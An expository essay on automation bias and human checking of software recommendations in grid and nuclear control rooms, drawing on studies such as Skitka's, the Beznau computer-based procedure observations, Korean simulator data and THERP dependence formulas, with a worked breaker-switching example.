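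"Verify" failed partly because the prompt appeared with every recommendation, right or wrong, so it didn't help students tell when checking mattered. A student could also ignore it and press the button, and nothing in the procedure would show that the check had been skipped. Vagueness can't fully explain the failure, because the students knew where to look. When a recommendation was about a gauge, that gauge was on the same screen.

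Skitka concluded from the scenario studies that people act before looking at the other evidence. If so, a remedy has to get them to look, and changing their opinion of the machine is an indirect way to do that. Skitka wanted future research to find designs that "encourage, if not demand" that operators consult several sources before deciding.

Vague instructions are a problem for operators too. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 140 American control centers process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. An operator told only to "verify the recommendation" would not know which of those readings to check.

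In a randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, and they were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. Operators will probably skip a check more often if it takes three logins and a telephone call, even when the procedure requires it.

### Which reading would contradict the recommendation?

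A specific check states what to read, where to read it, and what value would make the operator refuse. For the Dale recommendation, it could be "Read the meter on the supply behind breaker 7, and if it shows much less than 30 MW, do not open breaker 12." The operator has to look at the meter to complete this check, and then has a number to write down or say aloud to a colleague.

The operator has to check a reading that would differ if the recommendation were wrong, and many readings would be the same either way. The table shows what the operator in the Dale example would see with breaker 7 closed, as the tool assumes, and with it open, as it really is.

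| Evidence | Breaker 7 closed | Breaker 7 open |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 meter | 432 MW | 432 MW |
| Dale's total demand | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| Breaker 7 in the database | "Closed" | "Closed" |
| Flow through breaker 12 | 30 MW | 60 MW |
| Flow on the supply behind breaker 7 | 30 MW | 0 MW |
| Switching log for breaker 7 | No entry | This morning's entry |

An operator could read the first three rows carefully and learn nothing about breaker 7. They also come to mind first, because Line 1 is the reason for the recommendation and operators normally look up breakers in the database. Each of the last three rows would expose the error. The log is probably the best of them because it doesn't depend on the substation's instruments, but it helps only if the crew's work was entered promptly.

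Control rooms already run a state estimator, a program that fits a model of the grid to the available measurements. It would often flag a 30 MW disagreement like this one, but it works less well where measurements are sparse, as they could easily be at Dale. Choi and colleagues list this weakness as a problem that generative AI might help with.

A fresh power-flow run, which calculates how power divides among the lines for a given set of breaker positions, generation and demand, will fail as a check if it uses the same database as the tool. When the operator enters the tool's two moves, the program will repeat the tool's mistake, showing 362 MW on Line 1 with Dale safely supplied, and the operator will be more confident than before.

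To get something useful from the run, the operator should first see whether it can reproduce the present:

1. Run the calculation on the grid as it stands, without either proposed move. It puts 30 MW on the supply behind breaker 7, where the meter reads zero.
2. Set breaker 7 to open, as the log has it, and run the calculation again. It now puts zero on that supply and 60 MW through breaker 12, which matches the meters.
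3. Add the tool's two moves to the corrected model. Dale has no supply left.

The check also shows that the recommended 80 MW generation shift is enough by itself to bring Line 1 within its limit. The shift takes 40 MW off the line, leaving it at 392 MW, 8 MW below the limit. To reach the tool's forecast of 362 MW without operating breaker 12, the operator would need to shift another 60 MW, for 140 MW in all. The extra cost is presumably why a tool would recommend operating the breaker.

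The operator can test the generation shift on the grid with a small first step. The tool assumes that half of any shift comes off Line 1, so shifting 20 MW should lower the line's loading by about 10 MW. If the loading falls by only 4 MW, the assumption is wrong, and the operator has lost little by finding out. The step has to be large enough for its effect to stand out from the line's normal variation. Breaker 12 can't be tested in steps because it is either open or closed, so the operator needs the evidence about breaker 7 before operating breaker 12.

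These checks assume that the operator sees a reason to look, and one who already believes that breaker 7 is closed may not. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI recommendation matched pathologists' wrong estimates of how much of a tissue sample was tumour. The agreement strengthened the wrong estimates, an effect the experimenters called false confirmation. If the operator and the tool both got "closed" from the same database, their agreement adds no evidence that the breaker is closed. The type of action, here opening a breaker that feeds a town, should therefore trigger the check, whether or not the operator has doubts. Having the operator judge the situation before seeing the recommendation may also help.

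### Choosing what to check

Operators can't check every fact behind a recommendation, and most aren't worth checking. The limit on Line 1, for example, rarely changes. The position of Breaker 7 is much more worth checking because someone entered it by hand, a crew was working nearby that morning, and a town would lose power if the entry were wrong. Equally important, the operator can check it against a source the tool didn't use.

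Recommendations that an operator has seen many times need a different kind of check from new ones. A fixed plan uses the same switching each time, but the forecast, maintenance work and actual breaker positions change. When a familiar plan comes up again, a minute of checking is better spent on that day's data than on the substation drawing.

The makers' own descriptions of their tools are a good place to find gaps. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a program from the grid company Elia that planners at two European grid operators are testing. The program tries tens of thousands of breaker arrangements per second with a simplified calculation, then checks the promising ones with a full power-flow calculation. The full check covers line loading, with everything in service and after contingencies. It does not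 cover whether the equipment could withstand and interrupt the current of a short circuit in the new arrangement, or whether the generators would stay in step after a disturbance (dynamic stability). The designers rely on the operators to study these where necessary.

According to the designers, planners in Germany spend about 45 minutes on breaker arrangements, and planners in Belgium try to finish in under 30. The program may use up to 15 minutes of that, which leaves people only about 30 minutes in Germany and 15 in Belgium to review the proposals and run any extra studies. A planner who spent that time repeating the line-loading calculation would be checking the one thing the program had already done well.

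Models can also differ from the physical equipment. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports a test on 71 past operating days of German grid data. Some connections in the data did not represent anything a person could switch, and components did not always match real ones exactly. The paper describes the proposed solutions as plausible on first assessment but in need of further review. GridOptions has a simpler form of this problem with switches that an operator can't work from the control room. Viebahn and colleagues list excluding them as a possible extension, so the operator has to check whether someone would need to drive to the substation.

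Another check is to ask what the ranking measures. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same day-ahead problem at TenneT. It compares plans by the worst line loading after a contingency, how far the arrangement departs from normal, the number of switching actions and the time spent away from the usual arrangement. These criteria are sensible, but all four scores come from the model, so they don't show whether the model is right. The top-ranked plan may need as much checking as the one below it.

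Some tools would have rejected the Dale recommendation without detecting the bad entry. Even with breaker 7 closed, opening breaker 12 would leave the town with one supply, and both GridOptions and Elia's program discard arrangements in which a single contingency cuts off part of the grid. But this safeguard uses the same breaker data. If Dale had a third supply, the program would count two remaining after breaker 12 opened and accept the plan, when there would actually be only one. The town would keep its power but be one failure away from losing it.

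A warning from the tool about its own uncertainty would have a similar weakness. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and others for a grid assistant that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in an action is low. This would be useful in unfamiliar conditions, but the software treats a hand-typed "closed" the same as any other "closed", so there is no reason for its confidence to fall.

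Experienced operators probably know more useful checks than any designer does, and an easy way to collect them is to ask. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed grid arrangements to operators at European grid companies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The answers included new overloads, unsafe voltages, too much switching and the need to coordinate with neighbouring grids, and the researchers turned them into rules for the software. A control room could ask its own staff the same question and keep the reasons that software can't yet handle as checks for people. For example, the answer "I'd want to know whether the crew is still out there" needs little rewording to become a specific check.

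### Experts doing their real work

Skitka's students had no stake in the flights, and there is decent evidence that professionals do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Of the studies that found it, five used paid online workers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their jobs. In three, experts did tasks that matched their real ones, and the evidence for bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts suitable tasks.

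Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier work came from participants who had no reason to review the recommendations properly. This is plausible, but the number of studies is small, and the groups of five, two and three add up to ten studies, not nine. The sorting also happened after the results were known. Studies of experts tend to have few participants, which makes a real effect easier to miss. Many of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also accepted wrong advice despite their expertise.

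In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) came closer to everyday work than most studies do. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This figure can't be compared with Skitka's 65 percent (3.92 of 6), which is the share of wrong recommendations that people followed, whether or not they would have been right alone.

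Half of the images in each round had a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on it less. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an operator's confidence when accepting a recommendation is poor evidence that the operator has checked it.

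Training for responsible work may help people reject wrong advice even outside their specialty. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), researchers gave people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public an identification task with an AI adviser. On easy items where the adviser was wrong, the odds that a West Point participant followed it were about 60 percent lower than for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. The true difference could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. West Point also selects its students, so the difference may come from admissions as much as training.

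Field research suggests that expertise with a tool consists of knowing where it can be trusted. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) draws on observations of and interviews with British air traffic controllers, who kept learning through their normal work where they could and could not trust each of their tools. This knowledge is much more specific than a general level of trust, and it is close to what a list of checks is meant to record. It also takes time to build. A tool that proposes arrangements no operator has used before is most valuable, and hardest to judge, where operators lack experience.

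There is very little direct evidence on grid operators. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues developed a method for measuring operators' trust, workload and performance when software recommends responses to contingencies, and tried it on one participant (*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, 2022). Operators probably follow wrong recommendations less often than Skitka's students did, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they do.

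### Pressing the button, and who gets the blame

NERC has warned that operators could gradually end up merely "pressing the button". Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a ten-step scale of automation by Parasuraman and colleagues that makes this shift easier to see. At step 4 the computer suggests one action, and at step 5 it carries out the action if the person approves. At step 7 it acts on its own and then informs the person. If an operator at step 5 approves everything without looking, the control room is at step 7 in practice, even though the software and the written procedure haven't changed.

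Operators are more likely to stop checking carefully when a tool is usually right. If an operator handles five recommendations per shift and one in 200 is wrong, a wrong one appears about every 40 shifts, and every careful check in between confirms that the tool was right. Skitka's students received wrong recommendations far more often and still followed most of them.

A serious objection to this approach is that people can't stay vigilant against a machine that is nearly always right, so a rule requiring vigilance will fail and then be used to blame the operator. The claim about vigilance is well supported. Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021), in *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, told grid engineers that repetitive checking produces errors even over 90 minutes, which is much shorter than a shift. Their slides also quote a NERC statement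 that people often cite human error as the main cause of up to 80 percent of accidents in complex, high-risk systems. Such figures partly reflect who touched the equipment last. If Dale loses power, it will be easy to blame the operator who opened breaker 12 and overlook the failed signal and the hand-typed entry.

An order to "always verify" has no limit, so after an accident a manager can always find something the operator did not verify. Specific checks do have a limit. If a tool makes 40 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, spending 15 minutes verifying each one would take ten hours. If the operator instead checks only the eight that involve opening a breaker, and each needs two one-minute readings, the checks take 16 minutes. An operator can do that every day, and a supervisor can see whether the schedule allows it.

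Specific checks also make responsibility easier to divide. The operator is responsible for taking the two readings and for refusing the recommendation when they contradict it. The people who wrote the check are responsible for choosing useful readings and putting them where the operator can see them, and those who run the database are responsible for its entries. If the operator took both readings, found nothing wrong, and Dale still lost power, the check was badly chosen and the control room should change it.

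This reply does not work everywhere. Managers can use a checklist to collect signatures, and an operator who has signed forty times without looking is worse off than one who never had a list. The list also covers only the failures that somebody thought of, so operators still need a general habit of questioning to catch the rest. And some checks are a poor substitute for maintenance. The signal from breaker 7 had been broken for a week, and repairing it, or at least showing the age of the hand-typed "closed" beside the recommendation, would have helped every operator on every shift.

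## How automation changes a crew's checks on one another

When an operator skips a check, a colleague may notice, but only if the colleague can see what the operator is about to do and knows what the action is for. In a conventional nuclear control room, the crew gets much of this information from the normal way of working. The gauges, alarm tiles and switches cover one long board that everyone can see. In an emergency, the shift supervisor reads a paper procedure aloud and asks for the readings it needs. A board operator finds the gauge and calls out the value. The supervisor then decides whether the plant meets the step's condition and either orders an action or moves on. Everyone within earshot hears each step and value, so if an operator reaches for the wrong switch, the others can see the mistake and have just heard which switch is correct.

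Fetching data for the supervisor keeps the board operators busy. One told researchers that it left no mental capacity for following what the plant was doing. Software can fetch the data instead, but then the crew loses the conversation that went with those requests.

### A Swiss plant puts its emergency procedures on a screen

In the 1990s, the Beznau nuclear plant in Switzerland added a computer-based procedure, a new alarm system and graphic displays to its conventional control rooms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored a study of the change, in which Emilie Roth and John O'Hara watched and interviewed five crews of four to six people during simulator training in 1997. The NRC published the study in 2002 as *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (NUREG/CR-6749).

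The software collected the readings for each step, worked out whether the plant met the condition, and showed the supervisor what to do next. It waited for a click before moving on, and the supervisor could override it at any point. It could not operate equipment, so the supervisor still had to ask a board operator to act, in effect passing on the software's recommendation.

The utility changed the crew's roles to suit the software. Supervisors worked through the procedure largely on their own. The board operators watched the alarms, and during the first procedure after a reactor shutdown they could, without asking the supervisor, start a safety system that had failed to start by itself. A shift engineer, who joined about ten minutes into each simulated accident, monitored the whole plant. The utility reasonably expected people using different information to catch each other's mistakes, but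 they had to tell each other what they saw, and the software had removed their main reason for talking.

"It is more quiet with the CBP," one operator said of the computer-based procedure. Supervisors had to remember that the rest of the crew couldn't see their screen, and decide what to tell them. One read out every main step and its result, while others announced only the important ones. Another supervisor described the problem, the planned solution and the current goal in plain words, and that crew agreed that this had improved its communication. Board operators now had to make an effort to listen, and one supervisor sometimes had to repeat a request before anyone responded.

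Most board operators thought they understood the plant better than before, because they had time to watch it. A couple thought they had lost the overall picture. Several crews said communication was poor at the start of the week but natural again by the fourth day. These are opinions from a first week of training on fairly simple accidents, and the researchers did not measure awareness or performance.

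### What happened when the procedure was wrong

The observers saw three cases in which the software directed the crew toward an inappropriate action, and the crews caught all three. In one, the reactor was losing coolant through a small leak, and the crew had to cool the plant by no more than 55 degrees per hour. The average cooling rate over the past hour was within the limit, so the software indicated that the crew should release steam to cool the plant. The supervisor asked the board operators to do so. They had seen on a trend display that the recent rate was above 60 degrees per hour, and they knew that emergency water was already cooling the plant. The operators objected, and after discussing it the crew overrode the software.

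This is close to an ideal peer check. The board operators had evidence that was hidden in the software's average, and the supervisor could not act without them. But the training instructor said that other crews had followed the software at the same point and increased the cooling, which the instructor considered wrong. So having the same roles and displays did not guarantee that a crew would catch the problem.

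In another case, a failed sensor made the software recommend a procedure meant for a reactor that is still producing nuclear power after shutdown. The supervisor may have switched to it by accident, since a button for changing procedures had replaced the one for the next step. The shift engineer knew all along the warning was false, but did not know that the supervisor had acted on it. The crew discovered the mistake when they reached the step for injecting boron, which slows the nuclear reaction.

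In the third case, a rule let the crew stop emergency cooling only if a reading was "stable or increasing". The reading was falling slightly, as expected while the plant cooled down, so the software kept sending the crew around the same loop. The shift engineer judged it safe to stop, and the crew double-checked before doing so. With paper procedures, the supervisor would have made that judgment from the start.

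In two of the three cases, someone other than the supervisor spotted the problem. The NRC reports that this fits earlier findings that people who use such software may accept its assessment without enough thought. Crews caught the problem in all three cases, but this does not establish a success rate, because the training staff knew of similar cases with other crews, including at least one that a crew missed. The Beznau crews also had long experience with the paper procedures. A crew that had only used the software might not know a step's purpose well enough to object to it.

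During one exercise, a crew had a serious breakdown in communication. A major steam line broke, and the board operators noticed and closed the valves that isolated it. By the time the software reached the step that checked for a break, the readings were normal. Nobody told the supervisor, who finished the exercise unaware of the break. The shift engineer worked it out from the alarm history but did not mention it either. This did no harm because the board operators had closed the right valves, but if they had closed the wrong ones, the supervisor would have had no chance to object.

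When checking the software, the operators sensibly preferred to compare its conclusions with the board. They saw little point in rereading its logic, which they assumed was correct.

### How often checks recovered an error

The best counts of crew errors and recoveries come from Korean simulators. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) compares errors by licensed crews in analog control rooms with errors by crews in fully digital ones, where each operator has a workstation with four or five monitors. It counts a recovery when the person who made an error, or a colleague, corrects it. The last row of the table gives the totals.

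| Kind of task | Errors recovered, analog | Errors recovered, digital |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | 6 of 17 (35%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Planning and giving instructions | 23 of 83 (28%) | 40 of 146 (27%) |
| Carrying out actions | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 77 (13%) |
| All four | 40 of 128 (31%) | 65 of 251 (26%) |

The crews left most errors uncorrected in both kinds of room, but they corrected errors in carrying out actions, such as closing a valve, much less often in the digital rooms. If the errors are treated as independent, the true recovery rate for actions plausibly lies between 26 and 66 percent in the analog rooms and between 7 and 22 percent in the digital ones, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The improvement in gathering information could easily be due to chance. The digital rooms had only one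 error in interpreting the situation, too few to support a conclusion about those rooms.

Park and colleagues suspect that managing the screens, such as finding and arranging displays, makes actions harder to get right. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity* (2026) notes that a complex procedure in a digital room can require operators to search several displays and combine scattered cues. Another possible reason is that a click on a personal workstation is much harder for a colleague to see than an arm reaching across a board. The data can't separate these explanations because they pool self-checks with peer checks. The analog and digital crews also worked on simulators of different reactor types.

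The counts probably understate the effect of peer check, which is meant to prevent errors before the action. If a colleague stops an operator from using the wrong switch, no error occurs and none is counted. Digital rooms had more errors, but their crews did not necessarily err more often. They made 77 action errors in 3,771 opportunities, a rate of about 2 percent, but Park and colleagues do not give the matching figure for analog rooms.

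Experiments with 36 licensed operators and 36 students examined self-checking by people working alone. The licensed operators recovered 12 of 52 errors (23 percent) on a very simple simulator and 3 of 27 (11 percent) on a more complex one. The students recovered 6 of 68 and 0 of 82. One established method of estimating error rates assumes that self-review removes nine errors in ten, which looks very optimistic compared with these results.

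Comparing the lone licensed operators with the digital crews gives a rough idea of what colleagues add. On the more complex of their simulators, the lone operators recovered 1 of 12 errors in gathering information, while the crews recovered 15 of 27. For errors in actions, the rates were almost the same, at 1 of 9 for the lone operators and 10 of 77 for the crews. Park and colleagues infer that peer checking may help. On these figures, it seems to help people notice a misread value, but there is no sign that it helps them notice a wrong click. However, the numbers are tiny, and the lone operators used much simpler simulators than the crews.

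### What higher automation did to the person at the screen

A colleague can't check much without a good picture of the plant. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, tested how that picture changes as software takes over more of a procedure. Twenty students, mostly of nuclear engineering, each handled a simulated leak in a steam generator three times, in random order, using a different version of the procedure each time:

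- a paper procedure
- the same pages on a screen, with links between procedures and controls
- a computer-based procedure that also brought up the readings and controls needed for each step

The experimenters froze the screens once during each run and asked the students about the state of the plant. Performance was best with the computer-based procedure, about 22 points above paper, but workload and awareness were both lowest. If the awareness scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, as the method implies, the students scored about 19 percentage points lower than with paper on what was happening and 18 points lower on what would happen next. Their understanding of what the readings meant did not change significantly. Qing and colleagues think that students using the most automated version mostly watched the procedure screen and stopped looking for information elsewhere.

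Even this version, which only showed students the relevant readings and left the decisions to them, seems to have made them lose track of the other readings. The better performance came from runs in which the procedure was correct, and the experiment did not test whether students who do well by following a correct procedure are badly placed to notice an incorrect one, as they may be. The students also had only three hours of training and some practice, and they worked alone, so no one else could fill gaps in their knowledge.

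Expertise may protect against some of this. In simulated reactor startups, Park and colleagues estimated that students were about four times as likely to make an error on automatic tasks as on manual ones. Many had stopped watching the core temperature while the software raised the power. Licensed operators showed no significant difference between the two kinds of task. The evidence for the students is fairly weak, as the result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

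### Research on human-AI crews

Recent nuclear research has examined how one person works with one machine much more than how automation affects the rest of the crew. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had students carry out an emergency procedure alone. In one condition, the software acted only when the student approved. In the other, it acted by itself except in particular situations, and the student could step in. Overall workload was 22 out of 100 with approval and 25 without, not a significant difference, although the students felt more time pressure when the software acted by itself.

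They also compared the approval arrangement with an earlier experiment in which student crews of three did similar tasks without automation. The crews rated the demand of listening to and understanding speech at 70 out of 100, while students working alone with the software rated it at 10. Automation does not explain that drop, because people working alone have nobody to listen to. But a plant that used the software to replace a crew with one person would get the same drop, and it would also lose the peer check.

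Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI for use in nuclear plants and sorted them into four groups: how trustworthy the system is, how it performs, how skilled the operator is and how risky the situation seems. Their formula for trust includes a user, a system and a context, but no term for a colleague who disagrees. One study in the review found that people in high-risk situations relied on automation more than on human teammates, while another found that higher risk reduced trust and use. Yamani and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how the particular risks of running a nuclear plant affect trust in language models.

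In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a discussion paper from the Halden research project in Norway, Bye (2026) expects operators to move from manual work to monitoring and review. Bye doubts that people who have only ever monitored could step in when needed, and asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight. Bye insists on human oversight wherever AI directly affects the plant, and says designers must plan the human role from the start.

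Bye also suggests what the paper calls a wild idea, having a language model give operators good and bad advice at random so that they have to stay alert. This could be useful in a simulator. On a live desk, every bad suggestion that an operator failed to catch would become a real error unless something else blocked it, and operators would soon have good reason to ignore all of the model's advice.

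None of this work measures whether a crew catches a bad suggestion from an AI system more often than one person does. The closest evidence is still the 1997 observations at Beznau, which were of a system that nobody would now call AI.

### From one control board to separate desks

A nuclear crew in an emergency works on one plant and one procedure, whereas grid control rooms often divide the work among desks. For example, one operator may switch lines while another balances generation against demand, each using different screens. A grid operator may therefore never have had the running commentary that the Beznau crews lost.

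The most hopeful finding from Beznau is the hardest to apply to grid control rooms. Plant managers thought that crews would naturally stay in step because the supervisor had to ask someone else to carry out each action. A system operator who can accept a recommendation and open the breaker from the same desk doesn't have to ask anyone. The objection to the cooling step came from the people the supervisor needed to carry out the actions, and a grid control room like this may have no such people. A control room that wants this kind of objection has to deliberately involve a second person in the action.

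The communication failures do carry over to utility control rooms. A FirstEnergy operator realized that the computer system was failing but apparently told no one, much as the steam line break went unreported, though in that case the problem had already been fixed. A recommendation that works can cause the same trouble. If one operator accepts a switching plan and it clears the overload, the operator at the next desk sees a line within its limits and has no reason to ask what changed.

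The recovery percentages do not carry over to switching. Nuclear procedures often return to the same equipment later, and this repetition revealed all three errors that licensed operators recovered on the more complex simulator. After an operator clicks to open a breaker, there may be no later step that leads anyone back to it. Switching errors can also take effect immediately, as at Dale.

Qing's experiment may apply better to a grid desk than to a nuclear crew. Its participants worked alone at screens, which is a weakness in a study of nuclear accidents but is close to how many system operators work. The size of the effect will differ for experienced operators, but it would be rash to assume that an operator following a tool's plan is also keeping track of everything outside that plan.

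Two habits from Beznau would be easy to adopt in utility control rooms. The first is to say the goal and the assumptions aloud before acting, as the third supervisor did. If an operator says "I'm opening breaker 12, and Dale will stay on the supply through breaker 7", a colleague who took the maintenance crew's call that morning can object at once, even without having seen the recommendation. An operator who says only "I'm taking the tool's second option" gives colleagues nothing to disagree with.

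The other habit is to ask a colleague for a reading even when it is already on the screen. One Beznau supervisor did this so that the whole crew would know the value. In the Dale example, the operator could ask a colleague at the next desk for the flow on the supply behind breaker 7, and the colleague would look at the meter and answer "zero".

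## Choosing a peer check that is independent of the machine

The colleague who answered "zero" could expose the error because the operator asked for a reading without saying what it should be. If the operator had instead asked, "The tool has 30 MW on Dale's other supply, does that look right to you?", the colleague might have seen 30 MW on the tool's screen and agreed. The log would show a peer check in both cases, but in the second case both people would have relied on the same hand-typed "closed".

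### Who checks whom

People and an automated adviser can check one another in three basic ways. A colleague can check the operator's decision to accept a recommendation, the operator can check the machine, or the machine can check the operator's plan. For each check, the table lists what the two sides share and what each has separately.

| Arrangement | Separate | In common | Likely result at Dale |
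|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague checks the operator's acceptance | The colleague's attention and memory | The recommendation, the tool's data and the operator's account of both | The colleague agrees, unless they remember the maintenance crew |
| The operator checks the machine | The operator's training, and any log or meter the tool doesn't use | The tool's data, if the operator stays on its screen | The operator finds the error only by reading the log or the meter |
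| The machine checks the operator's plan | The plan, which the operator made before seeing any output | The database behind both | A program that checks only line loadings shows no problem |

Having a colleague check the operator's acceptance of a recommendation is closest to an ordinary peer check, and it works well against slips. If the recommendation names breaker 12 and the operator's cursor is on breaker 21, the colleague can see the mismatch. But the colleague is comparing the action with the recommendation, so the check doesn't catch errors in the recommendation itself.

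An operator's check of the tool is independent only to the extent that it uses other sources. Rereading the tool's table of line loadings is not an independent check, because it relies on the same numbers.

As the checker, the machine doesn't tire and can run through many contingencies quickly, and the operator already has a plan before seeing its output. But it can miss problems when its data is bad, and an operator who sees no warning may take that as approval. None of the experiments described below used a machine to check an operator's plan, so it is unclear whether operators plan less carefully when they know a program will check them.

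### How much a dependent check is worth

Two people who each miss one error in five will together miss one in 25 only if the first person's miss has no bearing on the second's. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the NRC, accounts for this by defining five levels of dependence between two tasks. They range from zero, where failing the first task does not change the chance of failing the second, through low, moderate and high, to complete, where failing the first makes failing the second certain.

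The formulas start from k, the chance that the second person would miss an error if the first person had no influence. They give the chance that the second person misses it when the first already has. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate the five formulas from the handbook's final edition of 1983 (THERP is the handbook's method for predicting error rates). They also show that all five are cases of one formula:

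chance that the second person also misses = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. At moderate dependence a is 1/7, which gives (1 + 6k)/7.

Suppose an operator and a colleague would each miss 20 percent of wrong recommendations working alone. The last column is the operator's 20 percent multiplied by the colleague's chance of missing the same recommendation.

| Dependence | a | Formula | Colleague also misses, if k = 0.2 | Both miss |
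|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |

Out of 1,000 wrong recommendations, the operator accepts 200. A fully independent colleague catches 160 of those, a highly dependent one catches 80, and a completely dependent one catches none.

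The 20 percent is an illustration, but it matches the figure Swain and Guttmann use for a checker who does routine monitoring without written materials. They use 10 percent for a checker who has a checklist or procedure. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants and extrapolated from factory inspectors and their own experience in weapons production. Their range for the 20 percent figure is 10 to 90 percent.

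The parameter a can be understood as the fraction of the operator's misses whose cause the colleague is bound to share. At high dependence, this fraction is one half. If the operator missed the error because the database was wrong, a colleague who looks only at the same database cannot catch it, however carefully they look. If the operator missed it because they were tired, a rested colleague has a fair chance of catching it.

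Swain and Guttmann illustrate a shared cause of error with a technician who calibrates three instrument settings. If the technician had a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one wrong, and the errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician sets up the test equipment only once, and a wrong setup throws off all three. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a wrong setup at 1 in 100 and judge that nine times in ten the technician would grow suspicious when the second setting also seemed to need changing. All three settings would then be wrong one time in 1,000, a thousand times as often as if the errors were unrelated. A wrong entry in a control room's database is like a wrong test setup, but it may never produce the odd pattern that makes a technician suspicious.

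Choosing the level of dependence takes judgment. Swain and Guttmann say dependence rises when two tasks are close in time and space, and when the two people are alike in training, status and responsibility. When in doubt, an analyst should pick the higher level. Swain and Guttmann call zero dependence between a worker and a checker "most unusual", and assume high dependence when one member of a two-person team does the work and the other reads out the procedure and checks.

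Analysts have used the numbers attached to the levels unchanged for four decades, although Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a basis for them and that the handbook itself recommended revising them as data came in. Yang and Park tried to estimate a from simulated reactor startups by student operators, and their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 percent. Each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both actions, and the same student performed both, so the estimates are weak evidence about colleagues. They do suggest that no single level fits every pair of tasks.

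High dependence is a sensible starting assumption for a colleague who stands at the operator's screen and hears the operator's explanation. Such a check would cut the misses in the example from 20 percent to 12 percent, which is still worthwhile. That estimate may be generous, since the crews in Korean simulators corrected only about a quarter to a third of their errors.

### What happens to independence at work

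Checks are often less independent in practice than the rules require. Swain and Guttmann saw this at an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for certain bolts in a separate set of procedures, then watch the meter on the wrench as an assembler tightened them. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said so. Done properly, the check should have caught about nine errors in ten, but done this way it amounted to one person working unchecked.

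Hospitals also struggle to keep double checks independent. According to Human Reliability (2024), a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues found that staff carried out mandatory double checks more than 90 percent of the time, but independent ones only 1 percent. In focus groups run by other researchers, intensive care nurses said this was partly because the ward layout could make a second checker hard to find, the computer systems got in the way, other work competed for attention, and the checks had become routine.

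A second person who is present can absorb the first person's assumptions even if neither speaks. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) described a verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, operate the component and mark off the step. The verifier will naturally assume that the operator got it right, even if the operator misread the label. The department's solution was to have the verifier check later and alone. As the Dale example shows, this is too late for a breaker that feeds a town, so a control room has to separate the two people's judgments before the action. It can have the second person look at different evidence, or withhold the recommendation until that person has reported a reading.

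### Two people who each do less

Even a colleague who uses separate evidence may not check carefully. People tend to make less effort on a shared task than on one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. This also affects how they monitor automation.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Two of their three tasks were arithmetic and operating valves. In the third, a program diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, each time announcing what it would do. Participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings. The researchers told one group that each of them was solely responsible for this task. They told the other group that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same program, and that only the pair's joint result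 would count.

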